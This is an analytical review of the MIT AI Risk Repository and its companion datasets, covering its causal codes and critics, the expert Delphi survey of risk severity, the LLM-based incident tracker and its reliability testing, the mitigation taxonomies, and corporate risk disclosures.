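| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35% | 30% |
| Timing | Post-deployment 62%, pre-deployment 13% | 25% |

The most common combination, at 18% of entries, is a person deliberately causing harm with a deployed system. The second, at 14%, is a deployed AI system causing harm unintentionally. The balance between human and AI causes varies greatly between subdomains. Sources attribute 87% of the entries on false information to AI and 81% of those on fraud to humans.

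Slattery and colleagues worry that the small share of pre-deployment entries could mean writers are neglecting dangers that arise during development. That is possible, but the rule excluding documents about the sources of risk may have lowered the share, since one would expect those documents to discuss bad training data and careless design. Also, 46 of the 74 documents have at least one pre-deployment entry, so the subject is not especially rare.

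The paper also suggests that regulators could use the causal codes to choose interventions. They might use training requirements to address the human share, which it gives here as 37%, and technical standards to address the 42% attributed to AI. The data do not support this advice, because about three in five of the entries attributed to humans describe intentional acts. Technical measures, such as better identity checks, would be more useful than training against harms like voice-cloning fraud.

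The percentage of entries attributed to AI is also no guide to how much effort each kind of rule deserves. Sources attribute 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI, but the paper's own account of discrimination begins with the people who choose the data and design the system. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that dividing causes between humans and AI simplifies how the two interact. A regulator who took this seriously would look at how each harm comes about and who could prevent it. The entity code may still help to find relevant entries.

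The paper overreaches in a similar way when it says that its 1,725 examples give practical meaning to the term "high-risk AI systems". The examples can help a regulator understand what the risks are, but not how high they are, because that depends on severity and likelihood.

### Who uses the repository

The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports more than 360 citations of its work, including in the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports. These reports are prominent but not entirely independent of the repository, because the 2025 edition is one of its 74 source frameworks and Stephen Casper is an author of both that edition and the repository. The Initiative also mentions talks at NIST and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which show that officials were interested but not that either agency used the repository in a decision.

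A paper may cite the repository only to describe it. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), for example, summarises MIT's two taxonomies in a survey of existing schemes, alongside those from IBM and the auditing company Eticas. But the repository has also become part of a working tool. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near-harm, lists MIT's scheme on its website as one of its taxonomies.

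Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, offers its customers a combined framework of 16 risk types and 80 scenarios so that they no longer have to reconcile lists from MIT, NIST and others by hand. Its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, says in a testimonial for the MIT AI Risk Initiative that the repository gave the company "a structured starting point" for its risk taxonomy. He was already working on the problem of competing frameworks, and *The Unified Control Framework* (Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman, 2025) argues that fragmented rules and frameworks make governance more expensive. His testimonial is good evidence that Credo AI used the repository, but it is not an independent assessment of the repository's quality, because he also gave feedback on it and co-wrote one of its source frameworks.

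Researchers use the repository as a sample of what other researchers worry about. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the repository's risks with those that developers describe in their model documentation and with reported incidents. However, only 40 of the repository's 74 documents have a corresponding author at a university, so the sample also includes concerns from outside academia.

None of these accounts shows that the repository has made anyone safer, and citations and testimonials cannot show this. To find out, researchers could ask similar teams to assess the same AI system, some with the repository and some without, and compare how many important risks each team found. They would then need to follow the teams to see whether finding more risks led to better safeguards.

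### Criticism

Much of the reception has been favourable. IAPP's *Naming the unseen*, written for privacy professionals, describes the repository as a "meta-framework" that brings order to a fragmented field.

Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), who audit AI systems, cite MIT's 74 source frameworks in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* as evidence that the field has plenty of lists, and complain that almost all of them stop at naming risks. An auditor has to turn a named risk into a test, a measurement and a judgement about severity, and they argue that a taxonomy without these is useful only as a glossary.

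Their example is the leaking of personal information, which they match exactly to MIT's privacy subdomain. They use published benchmark results for an early version of GPT-4, in which testers put email addresses into the model's context and measured how often it disclosed them. The model never disclosed them when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, but it did so in 51% of trials with one example and 84% with three. They convert these rates into severity scores, and the worst score determines the grade, which is an E, the lowest available.

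This is a fair account of what MIT's catalogue lacks, and nobody could audit a system with the catalogue alone. But Eticas has a commercial interest in the argument. It also keeps most of its own tests and thresholds private, so someone who used only the public part of its taxonomy would have much the same problem.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* argues that taxonomies based on literature are slow to update and may miss harms as users experience them. Its researchers, from Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a language model to find about 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, dated from January 2025 to June 2026. One growing theme was grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. MIT's overreliance subdomain covers this harm because it includes emotional dependence, but someone reading only the heading "Overreliance and unsafe use" would probably not think of it. Reddit has its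 own bias towards young, male, American and highly educated users, so it is better as an additional source than as a replacement.

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) mention the MIT repository only in passing, but they argue that no taxonomy is neutral, because institutions with their own incentives decide what to name and measure. They say much of the discussion of AI risk treats it as a property of models, which favours technical fixes and pushes aside questions about rights, accountability and remedies.

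This criticism applies only partly to the repository. It includes subdomains for concentrated power, poor working conditions and failures of governance, and 77% of its documents mention at least one social or environmental harm. But neither of its taxonomies has a variable for who suffers the harm or who should put it right. In the electricity supplier's case, the check might reveal that the chatbot treats some customers unfairly, but it would not prompt the company to ask how those customers could complain or get their money back.

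## Linking risks to priorities, incidents and mitigations

The AI Risk Database does not record how serious a risk is, whether it has already harmed anyone, or what could prevent it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative addresses these questions in three separate datasets: a survey of experts, a tracker of reported incidents, and a database of mitigations (actions meant to make a risk less likely or less severe). All three use the 24 subdomains of the Domain Taxonomy, so a reader can look up the same risk in each.

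### Asking experts which risks matter most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research or policy. The panel included people from banks, universities, national governments and the British and Korean AI safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

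The experts answered four main questions:

- How severe will the harm from this risk be over the next five years? Each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.
- How vulnerable to it are seven kinds of actor, such as developers and users, and 14 sectors of the economy?
- How responsible is each kind of actor for addressing it?
- Which three of the 24 risks concern you most?

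In the last question, everyone could choose from all 24 risks. In the other questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters per risk varied from 34 to 163.

They answered the severity question for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their current practices but add no measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

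These five risks had the highest expected severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
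| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

The severity scores differ by only 0.05 points, so the order within this group means little. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%), and none fell below 5%. These percentages can't be added together, because one disaster, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, could count under several risks.

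"Catastrophic" also covers large financial losses. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. At $10 billion a year, five years of losses would reach half the new threshold. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" may therefore have been thinking of a large but familiar kind of loss, and the published percentages do not separate such losses from mass deaths.

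The panel's estimates may also be too high. Its members are specialists in AI risk, with no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. The team could track responses for 826 of the people it invited, and 20% of them completed the survey. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team says the bank did not influence the data or analysis.

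The second scenario also needs caution because the team kept its description short to avoid steering the experts, who may have imagined quite different policies. The fall from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities shows that they expect sensible measures to help, but it is not an estimate of what any particular measure would achieve.

The experts' priorities also depended on the question they were asked. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when the experts chose their top three concerns. Cyberattacks and weapons led that list, though only 27% of the panel chose them.

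The panel agreed more about who is exposed and who should act. It considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and developers of general-purpose AI. The team argues that voluntary action is not enough, because a developer that slows down to improve safety bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit. This argument comes from economics, and the panel's ratings are consistent with it but do not prove it.

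### Turning incident reports into data

The AI Incident Database collects reports from the public and from specialists. It covers systems ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars, and Simon Mylius, an engineer at MIT FutureTech, told TIME that its loose structure made it "very, very difficult to see patterns". He developed the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a large language model to classify every incident using the same set of codes. Mylius presented the tracker as a proof of concept in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) and still leads the project.

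The company Arcola AI now runs the tracker's software. It passes the raw reports of an incident to the model, with written instructions for each classification. The model assigns the three causal codes, a domain and subdomain, a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, and a severity score for each type of harm. The tracker also lists possible causes and the level of confidence in the classification, and it shows ratings of effects on national security in a separate view.

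The severity scale has 13 types of harm and five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* bases ten types on work by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The expert survey used ten areas of harm adapted from the same work:

- physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage and financial loss;
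- environmental damage;
- toxic or malicious content;
- unequal treatment, and harm to human rights, democratic norms or privacy.

The tracker's team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know or can find out) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. An incident can have scores for several types of harm. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a low score may only mean that a journalist did not mention the harm.

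A case from Australia shows how the codes work. A patient agreed to let her urologist use an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and writes the notes. The scribe added a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The AI Incident Database lists this as Incident 1695. Applying the published definitions by hand gives these codes, though the tracker's model could choose differently:

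| Classification | Likely code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | The software made up the claim |
| Intent | Unintentional | Nobody wanted a false record |
| Timing | Post-deployment | The doctor was already using the software |
| Subdomain | 3.1 False or misleading information | The software inadvertently produced a falsehood |
| Psychological harm | Above negligible | The error devastated the patient |
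| Physical harm | Negligible | This would change if the false note led to the wrong treatment |

Another coder could reasonably choose subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, because the software failed at its basic task. The severity of the patient's distress is also hard to rate on a scale that has to include catastrophes.

### How reliable the tracker is

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of the classifier. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on final labels. The team compared those labels with the answers of eight language models.

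For severity, the team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the number of levels between the two ratings, so a three-level disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-level disagreement. The two reviewers scored only 0.31 with each other, which researchers conventionally call "fair". They reached 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels, but four of the eight models did worse than chance on those levels.

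The team then asked one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, to study the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions for the AI Act levels. With the five clarifications it suggested, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two reviewers on all five classifications. It was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer 94% of the time when the team repeated a question, compared with 69% for the least consistent.

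The result is promising, but the test was very easy. The team checked the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, and a single incident could move some scores by ten percentage points. The comparison also favoured the models, because the team compared the reviewers with each other but compared the models with labels the reviewers had agreed on after discussion. Discussion corrects careless mistakes, so either reviewer alone would probably also have agreed better with the final labels than with the other reviewer. On severity, a model can agree with the reviewers as often as they agree with each other and still disagree with them much of the time.

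The team plans to run a larger study, then reclassify the whole database and set aside some human-reviewed incidents for later checks. Meanwhile, the tracker is good for finding relevant cases, but anyone who wants to cite a severity score should read the original reports first.

### What incident counts leave out

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents, and the AI Incident Database had reached number 1697 by September 2026. Neither figure shows how often AI causes harm. Calculating an incident rate for AI medical scribes, for example, would require knowing how many appointments they transcribe and how many of those produce a harmful error, and voluntary reports don't provide either number.

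The reports also depend on who is looking for incidents. In September 2026 the AI Incident Database added the case of a Kansas police officer who used a licence-plate reader to follow his estranged wife, although a local broadcaster had reported his arrest in October 2022. A similar case from California entered the database within days. A cluster like this may reflect one person's search for related stories rather than a change in how often officers misuse the technology.

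Incident reports also leave some unavoidable doubt about an incident's cause, extent and severity, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which was written by people who run an incident database.

Some harms never appear as incidents. If thousands of employers each hire slightly fewer people because of AI, there may be no single event to report. The *AI Incident Tracker* team at the MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its scale misses harms that build up gradually, such as job losses. Environmental damage can also accumulate without an incident, as a data centre's emissions do. An earlier version of the tracker had only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage, yet the expert panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The scarcity of incidents does not show that this estimate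 is wrong, but it means the tracker cannot be used to test it.

### Cataloguing what people could do

The Initiative released a draft mitigation database in 2025. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes how the Initiative's researchers extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents and sorted them into 23 subcategories under four categories: governance and oversight, technical controls, operational controls, and transparency and accountability. Under governance, for example, the draft *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* included risk committees and the power to veto a system's release.

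The team could place 98% of the mitigations in this scheme, but it had revised the categories to fit those same documents, so the figure doesn't show how well the scheme fits measures from elsewhere. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) applied the scheme to responses to real incidents and needed four new categories. That is understandable, because frameworks mostly recommend precautions, whereas an organisation responding to an incident has to deal with harm that has already happened.

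The 2026 version draws on a much wider search. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* reports that the team screened over 12,000 records from academic and other sources. The team also asked 104 experts, who suggested another 90 documents. It accepted 47 documents published between 2018 and 2026, about half of them from 2025, and extracted 2,206 mitigations. As with the risk collection, the team excluded documents about a single risk or sector.

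A new taxonomy with two axes replaces the four categories. The first axis, "domain", records what a mitigation is meant to achieve, unlike the domains in the Domain Taxonomy, which sort risks. The second axis, "instrument", records how the mitigation brings about change. The distinction is useful because people can pursue the same aim in very different ways. To stop a model from writing malware, for example, a developer could filter its answers, or a government could require developers to test whether the model will write it.

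Four further classifications cover who acts, when, against which risk, and at what stage of risk management. Suppose a framework recommends that a person approve every AI-written record before anyone relies on it. The table describes that measure in plain words, not with the repository's own category names:

| Classification | What it records | The approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | The aim | Catch errors before they do harm |
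| Instrument | How it creates change | A rule for staff |
| AI actor | Who carries it out | The organisation using the system |
| AI lifecycle stage | When | While the system is in use |
| AI risk addressed | Which risk it reduces | False information |
| Risk management function | The stage of managing risk it supports | Reducing a risk that the organisation has already identified |

The researchers developed the two-axis taxonomy by repeatedly grouping the mitigations and revising the groups after comments from 45 experts. They then used a language model to help assign all the codes, and checked its output against that of human reviewers.

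As the Initiative states, a mitigation's presence in the database shows only that someone proposed it. Its guidance for AI assistants tells them to keep mitigations separate from evidence that they work. A measure that appears in many frameworks may be effective, but it may also be cheap, uncontroversial or easy to copy from an earlier list. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, criticises the MIT mitigation taxonomy for not recording how mature each measure is. The expert survey did not cover which mitigations would work or what they would cost, and the survey paper suggests a separate Delphi study on that question.

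### Following false information through the datasets

A hospital manager who has read about the Australian patient might look up the risk of false information in all three datasets. The survey places it among the five most severe risks. The tracker has real cases to learn from. The manager can filter the mitigation database for measures that address false information and that an organisation using AI can carry out.

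Together, the steps are a good way to find ideas, but their results do not combine into an estimate of the hospital's own risk. The experts considered harm worldwide over five years, and the incident concerns one patient. The manager would learn more about the hospital's risk by taking a sample of its appointments, comparing the AI-written notes with recordings, and counting the errors.

The search could also be too narrow, because each incident, like each risk entry, has only one subdomain. If the doctor accepted the note without reading it, overreliance also contributed to the harm, and the experts rated health care as highly vulnerable to overreliance. A manager who searched only for false information could miss measures that help staff stay alert to the software's mistakes.

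### Laws, companies and the Navigator

The Initiative has also studied what governments and companies are doing. With CSET, it has mapped more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, CSET's collection of material on AI governance. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the map records each document's legislative status and the risks, actors, industries, AI lifecycle stages and kinds of AI system it covers. Legislative status matters because a bill that never passed offers no protection. Even when a law is in force, a user has to read it to see whether it requires anything useful.

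*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. A language model searched for statements that acknowledged any of the 24 risks, and people checked every result. 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged none of the risks, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 (95% interval 54% to 70%).

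Of the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged discrimination, the risk companies mentioned most often. Sixteen percent acknowledged false information, and none acknowledged power centralization or competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how often companies acknowledged it.

Some of this silence is unsurprising, since a food company may have little to say about races between AI developers. Silence from companies that build general-purpose AI is harder to excuse. Of 13 such companies, 11 acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged that AI systems might act against human goals. The sample leaves out several developers of the most capable systems because they were not listed on a stock exchange. Public silence also does not prove neglect, because a company can manage a risk privately. Commonwealth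 Bank funded this study too, and some of the companies in the sample fund the Initiative or MIT FutureTech, though the team says none of them influenced the results.

The same review found that 71 of the 100 largest companies reported some mitigation but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without naming any of the 24 risks. The researchers had hoped to match each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but the companies rarely gave enough detail. The Initiative now proposes a reporting standard called PRIMER, intended to make descriptions of mitigations consistent. It would help most if companies used it to say which risk each mitigation addresses and how they know it works.

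The MIT AI Risk Navigator, an interactive website, connects the risks, expert ratings, incidents, mitigations and governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls it a research prototype and warns that some of its analyses may be preliminary. Its links depend on the codes in each dataset, so one doubtful code can produce a wrong link.
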